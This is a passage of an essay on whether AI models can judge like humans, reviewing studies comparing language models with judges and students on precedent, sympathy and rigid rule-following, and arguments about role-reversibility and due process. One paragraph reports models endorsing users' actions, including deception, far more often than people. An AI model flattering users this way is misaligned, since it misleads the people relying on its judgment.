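Philosophers have a standard example of what experience adds to information. In 1982 Frank Jackson described Mary, a scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. From books and a black-and-white screen, she has learned every physical fact about colour and how people see it. Then she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato. Jackson thought she then learns what it is like to see red, and concluded that the physical facts can't be all the facts.

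Jackson was arguing against a theory of the mind, and he later changed his view of it. For judges, the useful question in this debate is what Mary gains. Jackson originally said she learns a fact. David Lewis argued in 1988 that she gains abilities, such as recognising, remembering and imagining red. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul argues that some experiences, such as having a first child, teach people something they couldn't have learned otherwise and also change what they care about. Carol's judge could lack any of these.

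If the judge lacks a fact, the most obvious candidate is how prison feels. But the right prison sentence depends on how bad that feeling is, how long it lasts and what it does to people, not on the feeling itself. Mary, who has never seen colour, could still learn from surveys that most people would pay to keep their colour vision, and could make good decisions about a blind person's compensation. Jefferson's Oxford thesis (2019) argues that this account leaves something out. On his view, empathising with someone who suffers gives us more kinds of knowledge about their state than just which state it is, and we should use that knowledge when reasoning about what to do.

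There is some evidence that people misjudge how strong a feeling is when they aren't having it. In a 2011 study, Loran Nordgren, Mary-Hunter McDonnell and George Loewenstein asked people to judge harsh interrogation methods. Those who held an arm in ice water while they answered rated exposure to cold as more painful than others did. But those who had taken their arm out beforehand judged much like people who had never put it in. If past pain doesn't correct people's judgment of prison either, a judge who was once a prisoner might also underestimate how painful it is.

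If the judge lacks a skill, the gap will show in cases that nobody has described. A mother who has been away from her child for a year might realise that Carol could refuse visits because the goodbyes are unbearable, and that the judge should not read this as indifference. Someone who has only read about separation could learn this fact from the previous sentence. The ability Lewis describes would show in how often the mother thought of such things unprompted and was right. This could be tested by asking former prisoners, judges and language models to predict what happened to particular families during a prison sentence, then comparing their predictions with the families' accounts.

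The evidence that lived experience motivates compassion is more mixed than Obama or Sotomayor might have expected. *Having "Been There" Doesn't Mean I Care* (Ruttan, McDonnell and Nordgren, 2015) reported that people who had got through a hardship were often harsher than others towards someone failing to cope with the same one. In one experiment, participants read about an unemployed man who couldn't find work and began selling drugs. Those who had been unemployed but had since found a job showed less compassion than people who were still unemployed or had never been. In another, people who had been bullied were harder on a bullied boy who turned violent, though kinder to one who coped.

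The researchers think people forget how hard the experience was and remember mainly that they managed it. A judge who raised a child alone on a small income and never robbed anyone might think about Carol this way. The participants were members of the public reading short stories, not judges passing sentence, but the result means we can't assume a judge will be merciful to someone whose experience they share.

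### What models take from text

A language model is in something like Mary's position. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compares human and model ratings of about 4,442 English words. Thousands of people had already rated the words on, for example, how pleasant or exciting they are, how easy they are to picture, and how much people experience what each word refers to by smell or through leg movements. Two models from OpenAI and two from Google rated the words under the same instructions.

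The researchers then asked whether a model agreed with an individual person as closely as people agreed with one another. The table shows the number of rating scales on which they found no sign that the model agreed less closely.

| | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Gemini | PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion, salience and mental imagery (7 scales) | 7 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Senses (6 scales) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Movement (5 scales) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

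The early version of *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-4's ratings of words with human averages. The correlation was above 0.90 for how good or bad a word is, but 0.58 for how much it involves the legs and feet. GPT-4, which had learned from pictures as well as text, improved on GPT-3.5 most on ratings related to sight. OpenAI changed much else between the two models, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the pictures.

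A judge weighing hardship mostly needs concepts such as fear, shame and loneliness, which are closer to those on which the models matched people's ratings. The early version of the study also lists feelings inside the body among the sensory scales on which GPT-4 agreed with people. So the study gives little support to the idea that a model must misunderstand suffering because it has no body. Qiu (2025) goes further, reporting that human-like concepts can emerge from predicting language alone. But rating the word "prison" as very unpleasant is quite different from estimating what two years there would do to one woman. The ratings are also averages or typical answers, so they don't capture the differences between individuals that Kolber illustrated with Sensitive and Insensitive.

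*The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, May 2026) tested newer models in a more natural way. It gave 21 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 293 abstract nouns and asked for four things that came to mind for each. Another model sorted the answers into sensation and movement, inner states and emotion, social life, and word association. Compared with people doing the same task, the models produced many more word associations and far fewer emotions and inner states. They also attached these properties to different words than people did. No model's pattern correlated with the human one above 0.38, whereas the patterns of two groups of people would correlate at about 0.97.

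The human answers came from a study of German words, so translation could explain some of the gap, but a second experiment with different words and categories found almost the same gap. Larger models did no better. When Chlapanis and colleagues instead asked the models to rate words on scales such as emotion, the models came within about 0.1 of the human level, and larger models did better.

Models can answer many questions about feelings but are less likely than people to bring feelings up unprompted. If a judge asks a model to list the considerations in Carol's case, it may give the statutory factors in good order but leave out that the boy will wake up in a stranger's house. If the judge asks what the first week will be like for the boy, the model may answer well. This is a guess that extends findings about word lists to legal memos. A court could easily test it by giving models and probation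 officers the same files and counting what each mentions without prompting.

Language models do very well on tests of emotional understanding. In a 2025 study, Katja Schlegel, Nils Sommer and Marcello Mortillaro gave six models, including ChatGPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku, five tests that psychologists use on people. In a typical item, a man's colleague has stolen his idea and is being praised for it, and the test-taker chooses the reaction that would work best. The models averaged 81 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for the people on whom psychologists first tried the tests. Newer models are unlikely to do much worse. But the tests are multiple-choice and cover ordinary situations from offices and friendships. The correct answers usually rest on theory or expert opinion, and nobody checked any answer against what a real person felt.

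Readers also like how models respond to distress. In four experiments with 556 people, Dariya Ovsyannikova, Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello and Michael Inzlicht found in 2025 that readers rated replies from an AI as more compassionate than replies from people, including trained crisis-line workers, even when readers knew which replies came from the AI. Matan Rubin and colleagues found that year that readers thought the same reply less empathic if they believed an AI had written it. Neither result shows whether the writer understood anything, and a warm letter to Carol could accompany a sentence based on a complete misreading of her life.

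These replies also went to one person, with nobody speaking for the other side. In 2025, Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did, including when users described deceiving or manipulating others. A judge who behaved like that would side with whoever spoke last. To see whether models do the same with a court file, researchers could give them the cashier's statement and Carol's in both orders, then have each woman's lawyer question them. If the recommended sentence changed with the order or the questioner, the model would have the fault that critics feared in Obama's judges.

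In February 2023, a Colombian judge asked a chatbot to help decide a dispute about an autistic child's medical insurance and printed the exchange in the judgment. Contini, Minissale and Bergman Blix mention the case in *Artificial intelligence and real decisions*. They watched Italian judges deliberate and interviewed them, and they argue that feeling and reasoning work together when judges establish facts. In their view, AI cuts this process off by reducing a case to statistical links between pieces of text. Their observations can show how judges reach decisions, but not whether feeling improves those decisions or whether a judge who consults a model stops feeling.

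Legal Theory Blog's *Smuha on Poetic Justice and Generative AI* (2026) gives the abstract of an article in which Nathalie Smuha examines how AI affects Nussbaum's ideal of good judging. She argues that responsible use of generative AI could strengthen a judge's imagination and attention to the individual, that careless use could weaken them, and that designers should build in friction. One form of friction would be a program that only gives the judge questions, such as who will collect Carol's son from school on the day of the hearing, and never recommends a sentence. Given what Chlapanis and colleagues found, the court should write some of those questions itself.

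## Departing from a rule for the sake of fairness

A judge who thinks the two-year minimum is too long for Carol Dunn and her son could avoid it by holding that shouldering past a cashier isn't force, and that she therefore committed only theft. But that reading would also help the next robber, who may have no children and a much worse record.

A formalist judge applies the legal rule even when the result seems unfair. A realist judge also considers fairness, policy and the parties' circumstances. Aristotle thought that general rules inevitably give the wrong answer in some cases, and that correcting them, which lawyers now call equity, is part of justice. Knowing when to make such a correction is a plausible example of something judges learn from long experience and can't learn from statutes. Researchers have looked for this skill by giving the same case to judges, law students and language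 models.

### The general's appeal

Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, gave 31 American federal judges about 55 minutes to decide an appeal based on a real one from the International Criminal Tribunal for the Former Yugoslavia. The defendant was a general convicted at trial of aiding and abetting crimes against civilians by another army, which his own army had supplied. The appeal depended on whether the prosecution had to prove that he aimed his help specifically at the crimes, or only that he had knowingly made a substantial contribution to them. The real tribunal's appeal judges ruled both ways. In 2013 they cleared the real general, Momčilo Perišić, because the prosecution hadn't proved this "specific direction", and a year later, in another case, they held that the crime doesn't require it.

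Spamann and Klöhn randomly varied the precedent and the defendant. Some judges received an earlier decision of the tribunal that supported the conviction, and the others received one that supported overturning it. Neither decision was binding, but a judge would normally give it some weight. The defendant was either Ante Horvat, a Croat who regretted the violence and later helped lead a reconciliation commission, or Borislav Vuković, a Serb who mocked the tribunal and showed no remorse. The defendant's character is not part of the legal definition of the crime.

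The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges, although law professors had predicted that it would matter more than the defendant. The likeable defendant did much better than the other. *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2024) reports the same experiment with 91 students from elite American law schools, who followed the precedent and treated the two men alike.

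*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) tested the appeal on GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading public model when they began the study. (Eric Posner is the son of Richard Posner, the judge who doubted that novels make better judges.) The trial judgment was too long for the model, so GPT-4o first summarised it and the precedent, then read the summaries with the full briefs, the agreed facts and the statute. Posner and Saran ran each of the four versions of the appeal 25 times. The table shows the percentage of decisions that upheld the conviction, calculated from the differences they report between groups.

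| | Judges | Students | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likeable defendant, precedent for conviction | 40 | 91 | 100 |
| Likeable defendant, precedent against | 83 | 60 | 80 |
| Unlikeable defendant, precedent for conviction | 100 | 92 | 96 |
| Unlikeable defendant, precedent against | 88 | 61 | 72 |

GPT-4o upheld the likeable man's conviction 25 times out of 25 when the precedent supported it, while most judges voted to overturn it. But GPT-4o followed precedent less closely than the students did. When the precedent supported overturning the conviction instead, the students' rate of upholding it fell by 32 percentage points and GPT-4o's by 22. Posner and Saran suspect that GPT-4o tends to uphold convictions because most real appeals fail.

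The judges' percentages are less reliable than they look, because they represent only 4 judges out of 10, 5 out of 6, 7 out of 7 and 7 out of 8. Nearly all of the effect of likeability comes from the gap between the 4 out of 10 and the 7 out of 7. Chance alone would produce a gap that wide less than one time in fifty, so it is probably real. Strangely, though, likeability made almost no difference when the precedent was against conviction. That precedent should have made it easier for judges to clear Horvat, yet they upheld his conviction about twice as often as when the precedent supported conviction. Posner and Saran call this an anomaly and attribute it to the small sample.

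The two defendants also differed in nationality. A judge who was harder on Vuković may have disliked his mockery of the court or had a low opinion of Serbs in that war, and the experiment can't separate these two explanations.

In a larger study, *Judges in the Lab*, Spamann and colleagues (2021) gave a similar appeal to 299 judges from Argentina, Brazil, China, France, Germany, India and the United States. The effect of precedent was barely detectable. Their best estimate was that it mattered less than the defendant's irrelevant traits, and less than an arbitrary number shown to the judges before they chose a sentence. This strengthens the evidence that judges give precedent very little weight in this setting, but how much they favour a likeable defendant is much less certain.

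### Asking a model to be more human

Posner and Saran tried several ways to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges. They first asked it to predict how 25 federal judges would vote. It predicted that 18 would uphold the conviction in three versions of the case and 17 in the fourth, so neither the defendant nor the precedent made much difference to its forecast.

Then they told it to consider how sympathetic the defendant was, because real judges often do. The model mentioned Horvat's work for reconciliation but dismissed it, writing for example that it did "not mitigate the severity of his actions during the war". This prompt brought the model's average rates slightly closer to the judges', but only because the model stopped responding to the precedent. Asking it to consider how much the defendant regretted his actions didn't help either.

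Posner and Saran also gave GPT-4o *The Case of the Speluncean Explorers*, Lon Fuller's 1949 story about trapped cavers who kill and eat one of their companions. Fuller wrote five opinions by imaginary judges with different philosophies. GPT-4o predicted that two of these judges would uphold Horvat's conviction, two would overturn it and one would be unable to decide. But when Posner and Saran told the model to apply each philosophy itself, it upheld the conviction every time. When told to reason as a realist, it gave moral and policy reasons for the result that the precedent already supported.

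Telling the model that it was a subject in a social science experiment did not change its behaviour. The only prompt that made it respond to the defendant's character asked it to act as a legal scholar and say whether the trial court was right. Posner and Saran write that it then acted more like a human judge. By their description, however, the model agreed more often with the conviction of the likeable defendant, while the judges agreed more often with the conviction of the unlikeable one. When a newer model showed the same pattern as the first, Posner and Saran called it a reversed effect. Unless their description contains a slip, the scholar prompt made the model respond to the defendant's character in the opposite direction from the judges, which did not bring it closer to their behaviour.

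Posner and Saran then tested seven models, including GPT-4o again, at two randomness settings each. In 12 of these 14 replications, the model's decisions were closer to the students' than to the judges'; the two exceptions were both GPT-4.1. Even a model closer to the students could differ from them considerably. A model that followed the precedent every time would differ from the judges by about 58 points on average and from the students by about 35. Google's Gemini 3 Pro differed from the judges by 58 to 60 points and from the students by 33, so it must have followed the precedent almost every time, which made it more formalist than any group of people in the experiment.

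Some models did respond to likeability. Of the eight replications in which a model read all the documents in full, three showed an effect in the same direction as the judges' and one showed the reverse. Posner and Saran suggest that the summaries given to older models had removed the subtle cues about the defendant's character. That explanation is hard to reconcile with their description of the method, because the cues were in the briefs and the agreed facts, which GPT-4o received word for word. It seems more likely that the models differ or that the results are due to chance.

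### The cap on damages

In *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave 61 U.S. federal judges a more ordinary case than a war-crimes appeal. Beatrice Parker is terribly injured in an accident while her friend Gary Rodgers is driving, and the court values her pain, disfigurement and loss of enjoyment at $750,000. Kansas law would cap these damages at $250,000, while Nebraska law has no cap. The accident happened in one of these states, and both friends lived in the other. Each judge had 50 minutes to decide which state's law applied.

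Which state's law applies depends on where the judge sits. Wyoming has a firm rule of applying the law of the place of the accident. South Dakota has a looser standard, applying the law of the state with "the most significant relationship" to the case, which its courts have usually taken to be the state where both parties live. Klerman and Spamann also varied which friend was more likeable, using details such as whether someone worked as a paramedic or sold drugs.

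By the study's definition of the correct answer, the judges were right 52 per cent of the time. Likeability made no detectable difference. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, gave the same materials to GPT-5, 25 times in each of the eight versions, and it was right all 200 times. So was Gemini 3 Pro. Among older models, GPT-4o was right 90 per cent of the time and Llama 4 Maverick 75 per cent. GPT-4.1 always chose the state where the friends lived, so it got every South Dakota case right and every Wyoming case wrong.

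The judges' results make more sense when arranged by what the law required.

| Judges who applied the cap | Law required the cap | Law required full damages |
|---|---|---|
| Wyoming's rule | 3 of 5 | 1 of 8 |
| South Dakota's standard | 6 of 23 | 9 of 25 |
| Both | 9 of 28 | 10 of 33 |

About 30 per cent of the judges applied the cap whether or not the law required it. Posner and Saran suggest that many judges thought it unjust to deny a badly injured woman two thirds of her damages. A judge can think this even about a victim they dislike. Supreme courts in fourteen American states have struck down such caps, including the Kansas court in 2019, after the experiment. The experiment had so few judges that the preference for full damages could be due to chance.

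Some judges simply made a mistake. The legal test is where the two friends lived when the accident happened, and Rodgers moved away afterward. More than half of the South Dakota judges who reached the "incorrect" result wrote that the friends lived in different states. Nine of 23 judges made this mistake and awarded full damages, while five of 25 made it and applied the cap. The difference could easily be luck, but it could also arise if people check a convenient misreading less carefully than an inconvenient one.

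Other judges may not have made a mistake. Under the South Dakota standard, judges consider several factors, such as where the injury happened and where the parties' relationship was centred, and the state where both parties live is only "likely" to be the right one for damages. Posner and Saran therefore doubt that a judge who chose the place of the accident broke the law. Of the 61 judges, 48 worked under this standard. The other 13 had a clear rule, and ten of them followed it. Two of the remaining three openly relied on a public policy exception to avoid the Kansas cap.

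The comparison of 100 per cent with 52 was thus made mostly under a standard that may allow more than one answer. GPT-5 chose the same answer in all 100 of its South Dakota cases, but if the other answer was also lawful, this shows consistency rather than accuracy. A judge who relied on GPT-5 would risk what Schwartz calls discretion flattening.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both from 2025, are the newest models tested in either line of experiments. Nobody seems to have published a replication on models from late 2026.

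### Law or fairness, but not both

Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, tested the conflict between rules and fairness more directly. In six vignette experiments with about 50,000 decisions, they compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with members of the public and with legal professionals, some of them judges. The human participants balanced law and justice. The models largely ignored justice, in both their decisions and their reasons, when instructed to follow the law, and disregarded the legal rules when instructed to decide by justice.

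One can write down what balancing means. Let *J* stand for how unjust the rule's result would be in this case, and *R* for how much the judge values following the rule. A judge who balances departs from the rule when

*J* > *R*

If Carol faced a minimum of six months, most judges would probably apply it. At two years a few might look for a way to avoid it, and at ten years many would. Each judge has their own *R*, so the share who depart from the rule should rise gradually with the injustice. On Katz and Zamir's account, a model told to follow the law behaves as if *R* were enormous, and one told to do justice behaves as if *R* were close to zero. A court that wanted a model with a moderate *R* would have to find a prompt that produced one.

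Katz and Zamir had a little more success with prompts than Posner and Saran did. Asking a model to consider sympathy for a litigant, or to predict what judges would do, made it somewhat less formalist, though still far more rigid than people. Asking for reasons or supplying precedents had little effect. The models also varied much less than people when deciding the same case. Katz and Zamir think this consistency is generally a virtue but has drawbacks. One plausible drawback is that if every court overlooks the same thing, none will issue the unusual decision that makes the others reconsider.

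People also respond to instructions, but only to a degree. In two experiments with 300 laypeople and 339 legal practitioners, Katz (*Reducing Sympathy Bias*, 2026) found that sympathy swayed participants less when he told them to look at a statute's plain meaning than when he told them to consider the legislature's intention or policy.

The same rigidity appears outside the courtroom. Suppose a supplier faces ruin because its costs have risen sharply, and the customer has the right to insist on the agreed price. Bar-Ilan University's *AI and the Law*, a page on Katz's research, reports that people in such experiments sometimes gave up their rights or shared the loss, while GPT-4o almost never shared it and treated strict enforcement as legally and morally correct. The model was formalist even though a person deciding whether to enforce a contract, unlike a judge, has no duty to apply the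 law strictly.

*Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) reports five experiments in which people and models judged whether somebody had broken a rule. Like the people, at least some of the models responded to the rule's purpose as well as its text, including in new cases and when the instructions were worded differently. So a model might well allow an ambulance into Hart's park, because keeping it out would defeat the point of the ban. Carol's case is harder, because jailing a robber for two years is what the legislature wanted. To depart from the statute, the judge has to say that its purpose matters less than the boy, and this is where models seem to differ most from people.

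### What judges leave out of their opinions

Posner and Saran think the models are formalist mainly because they learn from what judges write. In the war-crimes experiment, the judges' written reasons discussed the precedent, the statute and occasionally policy, but never sympathy. The students, who hadn't been swayed by the defendant's character, gave the same kinds of reasons. Anyone relying on the judges' written reasons would conclude that the defendant's character played no part in their decisions. Posner repeated the point in an April 2026 lecture, where he said that AI learns the "official story" of the law and has no access to the motives behind it, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

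Other experiments also show a gap between reasons and causes. In *Heart Versus Head*, Wistrich, Rachlinski and Guthrie (2015) gave judges legal questions, varying only how sympathetic a litigant was. In one case, which they summarize on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, a defendant had entered the United States either to earn money for his sick daughter or to hunt down someone who had stolen from a drug cartel. The judges had to decide whether he had also committed forgery, a crime whose legal definition does not depend on why he came. Of the judges who read about the father, 44 per cent found forgery, compared with 60 per cent of those who read about the would-be killer. In another case, judges interpreted a drug statute more generously for a seriously ill man of 55 than for a 19-year-old with a mild illness.

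A judge who rules for the father may sincerely find the statute less clear when the defendant is a worried parent. If so, the judge couldn't write down the real reason even if they wanted to, and more candid opinions wouldn't solve the problem for a model that learns from them.

The explanation fits GPT-4o's failure to predict that a likeable defendant would influence the votes of 25 judges. But the law professors Spamann and Klöhn surveyed also failed to predict this, even though they knew many judges. GPT-4o may not have known about the influence because hardly anyone did.

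Several other results fit less well. Besides opinions, a model's training text includes a century of writing by legal realists, journalists' accounts of biased judges and, very probably, many of the published studies of whether daughters, lunch breaks and football results affect judges' decisions. GPT-4o could say how Fuller's realist judges would vote, so it had learned that judges can think this way. When it wrongly awarded full damages in an early version of the car-accident study, it cited the absence of a cap, an unofficial reason, in 7 of 21 opinions. The 17 judges who made the same decision never mentioned this and gave only official reasons.

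The switch between law and justice in Katz and Zamir's study also suggests another cause. A model that had only absorbed the official story should still give the law some weight when asked to be just, because that story treats law as part of justice. Dropping the rules altogether looks more like following an instruction literally. Developers train models to do what the prompt says, and Posner and Saran mention that developers may have built in respect for the law. The newest models in their studies were the most formalist, although all the models presumably learned from similar legal text. This suggests that the difference comes from the later stages of training, in which models practise on problems with checkable answers and perhaps learn to treat a case as another such problem.

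Researchers could separate these causes by testing a model before and after tuning. If the untuned version already follows the rule every time, the legal text is the more likely cause. If formalism appears only after tuning, developers could probably reduce it.

### Training on what judges do

A developer could train a model on the files and outcomes of past cases, without the judges' opinions. The model could then pick up causes of those outcomes that the judges never mentioned. If remorseful defendants won more appeals than defiant ones with equally good legal arguments, the model would learn to favour remorse, even if no judge had ever admitted doing so.

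Posner and Saran decided against training GPT-4o further, partly because published opinions wouldn't contain the missing factor and partly because lessons from a single war-crimes appeal wouldn't carry over to other cases. Training on outcomes would solve the first problem only if the developer had the briefs and the evidence. A published opinion may leave out the defendant's charity work because it is legally irrelevant, and the model would then have no way to connect the charity work with wins and losses.

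Judges also disagree about when to depart from a rule, so Paar's objection that a system trained on past decisions drifts towards the most common result applies here. If 30 judges in 100 would go below the minimum for a mother in Carol's position, a model that always chose the most common result never would. A model that copied the proportions instead would do so 30 per cent of the time, so two mothers with identical files could get different results by chance. Neither model would have learned why the 30 judges differed from the rest. Those judges might understand something about what happens to such children, or they might just have a lower *R*.

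Current methods may not get even this far. Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Like Us?*, compared how models and people allocate scarce goods that can't be split. The models' choices favored stricter standards of fairness than people's did, were more self-interested, and changed with the framing. Further training on existing data did little to align them with human judgments. Allocating goods is very different from sentencing, but it is a simpler problem, and the outcomes judges reach are messier training data than people's answers in an experiment.

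A model that learned how judges actually behave would learn their prejudices as well as their wisdom. It might give weight to a defendant's remorse, but also to his nationality, since the outcomes don't show that one is a wise consideration and the other a prejudice. By checking who came back to court, researchers could tell that a program imitating New York's bail judges did better than the judges, but no later event shows whether clearing Horvat was right.

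A model that behaved like the judges in these experiments would also be swayed by the defendant but justify its decision with precedent in its written opinion. Posner and Saran find it hard to imagine a democracy accepting this. People tolerate it in judges partly because they can't see it, but a developer who trained a model this way would know and could be asked to explain it in court.

### Wisdom or error

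Posner and Saran argue that the models are probably worse judges than the professionals, because the models decide like law students and nobody thinks that students are better judges than people who have done the job for years. But experienced judges could be better than students at running a trial, spotting a weak argument and writing a clear order, and still be worse at ignoring a defendant's charm. The students and GPT-4o are also less alike than the word "formalist" suggests. The students mentioned policy in 63 per cent of their reasons, the judges in 16 per cent and the model never.

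The precedent in the war-crimes case wasn't binding, and the real tribunal had itself ruled both ways. A judge could reject it for good reasons, so the judges who did so didn't necessarily break the law. But it is hard to defend rejecting it for one defendant and not for the other. Whether aiding a crime requires specific direction is a general question, and its answer applies to every later defendant. If a judge would answer "yes" for Horvat and "no" for Vuković, at least one of these answers is wrong. Posner and Saran note that remorse could suggest that Horvat never meant to help with the crimes, which would be relevant, but no judge made that argument.

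A wise departure should depend on facts that make the rule's result unfair. Horvat's work on the reconciliation commission might be a reason for a shorter sentence, but it doesn't make the definition of the crime any less fair to him. By contrast, if the cap on damages is unfair to Parker, the unfairness comes from what the court is deciding, which is how much of her loss she will recover. The 2022 experiment offers somewhat better evidence than the 2016 one that judges pursue justice, even though its numbers are weaker.

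Maroney's *Why Choose?*, a reply to Wistrich and colleagues, makes a similar distinction about emotion. She accepts that vague likes and dislikes can sway rulings that should rest on law alone, but thinks setting emotion against reason is a false choice, since these experiments show little about judicial emotion more broadly. Anger at a cruel act may alert a judge to a real wrong. Kahan and colleagues' finding that judges' cultural values didn't affect how they read statutes fits with this. Judges may have learned to guard against political bias, which lawyers often accuse them of, but not against warmth towards a sick girl's father, which few people complain about.

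Researchers could test judges and models for wisdom by changing Carol's file in two ways. In one pair of files, her son either has nobody else or has a father at home who can look after him. In the other pair, her son's situation stays the same, but Carol is either polite and tearful or sullen. A judge who departs from the minimum for good reasons should respond to the first change and hardly at all to the second. A judge influenced by how much they like Carol would respond to both. A model that never departs from the minimum would respond to neither, so it would not penalize Carol for being sullen, but it would send her son to strangers whenever he had nobody else. As far as the published summaries show, nobody has run this test on both judges and models while varying the injustice step by step.

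It also matters that a judge departs from a rule openly. The two Wyoming judges who refused to apply the Kansas cap said they were relying on public policy, so an appeal court could decide whether the exception covers the case, and the legislature could respond. If a judge quietly narrows the meaning of "force" because Carol seems nice, the appeal court sees only a debatable reading of a word. It may uphold that reading, and lawyers for violent robbers will then cite it.

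## Whether a judge must be someone who could be judged

Suppose a model identified the truthful witnesses, forecast missed hearings better than any bail judge, and weighed Carol Dunn's crime against her son's needs as the wisest judge would. Some lawyers would still refuse to let it sentence her. Since its decisions would be as good as anyone's, their objection must be that she is entitled to a human judge, not that the model has failed to learn something.

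Imagining a model whose decisions match the best judge's helps separate two kinds of argument for human judging. Arguments that fail for such a model are about what a model can learn, and those that still hold are about who has the right to decide.

### Judges who could stand trial

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, make an argument that plainly concerns the right to decide. It runs roughly like this:

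1. In a democracy, judging should be a form of self-rule, so whoever judges should be liable to face the same judgment in turn.
2. A machine can't stand trial or serve a sentence.
3. So a machine shouldn't judge, however good its decisions are.

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson call the property in the first premise role-reversibility, and they say the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants. Their main example is the criminal jury. A juror who votes to convict a defendant comes from the same public and could one day be in the defendant's place. They accept that juries didn't arise for this reason, but they think role-reversibility explains some of the jury's core features and is among the best reasons to keep it.

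Role-reversibility could matter because jurors may take more care if they can imagine themselves on trial. But the imaginary model already takes as much care as anyone, so this reason doesn't count against using it. Role-reversibility could also matter because it makes the jurors Carol's equals. They live under the law they apply to her, so a conviction is something citizens do to one another. Improving the model would not make it her equal in this way.

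Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, argue that role-reversibility makes mercy easier, that mercy is central to a humane legal system, and that it is impossible to automate even in principle. They trace the argument back to Aristotle and Seneca. A model can recommend a shorter sentence than usual, so they must mean more by mercy than a reduced sentence. Perhaps they mean that mercy is a gift that nobody is entitled to. If a program takes six months off the sentence of every single mother, each of them is entitled to the reduction, and a judge who grants it is applying a rule. But a reduction that nobody is entitled to looks much like the noise between judges that researchers complain about, and a single mother whose judge shows her no mercy has some reason to prefer the program.

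Many judges are very unlikely to face what they impose, which is more awkward for both papers. Inforrm's *I would rather be judged by a robot* (2026), an essay on a British media-law blog, quotes official figures for England and Wales in April 2026, when 69 per cent of court judges were 50 or older, 70 per cent had been barristers, and 1.6 per cent of judges were Black. The law against robbery applies to a 60-year-old former barrister as it does to Carol, but he is unlikely to be desperate enough to rob a pharmacy. In some courts the roles can't be reversed even in theory. A judge who is an American citizen can order a foreigner's deportation from the United States but can never lawfully receive such an order.

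If the argument requires only that judges be formally liable to the same law, human judges in criminal cases meet the requirement, but it gives Carol little protection. If it requires that they run a real risk of being judged, many human judges do not meet it, and neither does the machine. Defenders can reply that equality before the law depends on legal status, not on the likelihood of arrest. That seems right for crime, but it doesn't help the foreigner facing deportation, because the judge doesn't share the foreigner's legal status.

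Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, argues against the first premise. He grants that democracies need role-reversibility while humans do the judging, but holds that it serves further ends, which machine judges might achieve by other means. For instance, a human judge who wasn't subject to the law would be dangerous because he has interests and friends to protect. A model without interests of its own may not pose that danger, though the company that trains it could. If the purpose is to make the powerful live under their own rules, voters and legislators who adopt a machine judge will have to live under its decisions. These substitutes won't satisfy someone who values role-reversibility only for the equality between judge and defendant.

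### Reasons that somebody holds

Avery (2026), in *Introducing the "Hard" Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence*, collects other arguments that would still apply if the model were perfect. He borrows the philosopher David Chalmers's distinction between easy and hard problems of consciousness. Bias and secrecy are "easy" problems of machine judging because one can imagine solving them, though the work may be difficult. The hard problem is whether a machine-written text can have the authority of law even if it matches what a human judge would have written.

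One group of arguments starts from consciousness. Avery's main example is the law professor Joshua Davis, who argues roughly that when legal rules run out, the judge has to make a moral judgment, which requires weighing reasons from a first-person point of view and accepting them as one's own. In his view, machines have no such point of view, so what they produce only imitates a judgment. Peter Quinlan, an Australian chief justice, has a similar worry, according to *The AI fear keeping a Chief Justice up at night* (Neilson, 2026). After getting an AI to rewrite a poem he loves as Taylor Swift and Nick Cave songs, he concluded that AI's lack of conscious experience could make law "inhuman".

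Avery supports the step about machines with John Searle's Chinese room. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a sealed room with an English rulebook that says which Chinese characters to send out in reply to the ones that come in. The replies look fluent to people outside, but the person doesn't understand them. Searle concluded that following rules for symbols is not enough for understanding. Avery also considers Daniel Dennett's view that human consciousness may itself be a kind of illusion, in which case lacking it might count less against a machine. Avery answers that people at least treat reasons as their own and accept blame, whereas AI systems so far don't profess to. This answer is weak, because a developer could quickly train a model to profess both without changing anything important.

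Davis's argument also applies to only part of what Carol's judge does. Whether her son was in the emergency room is a question of fact, which the judge can answer without moral judgment. The argument does apply when the judge chooses a sentence or looks for a way to go below the minimum. Even then, courts don't ask whether the judge personally endorses the sentence. A judge who thinks the two-year minimum is cruel can still impose it, and the sentence is valid.

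If developers somehow built a conscious model, Davis's objection would lose its main premise, but Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's objection, which rests on role-reversibility, would remain until the state could also put the model on trial.

Other arguments concern being heard. According to Avery, Frank Pasquale holds that due process means making one's case to another person, who must answer in good faith and take responsibility for the answer. Avery imagines a woman who contests a fine in a small-claims court. A machine processes her statement, applies the rules perfectly and sends her a correct written decision. On this view, she did not get the hearing she was promised, because no person listened to her or took responsibility for the reasons.

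Human courts often break that promise too. In the bail hearings that Angelova and colleagues studied, judges had usually decided before the defendant appeared. If Pasquale is right, those hearings were defective whether or not the judges forecast well, and defendants would lose less if a machine replaced such hearings than his account of due process suggests. Courts might do better to use the machine for the paperwork and give defendants more of the judge's time.

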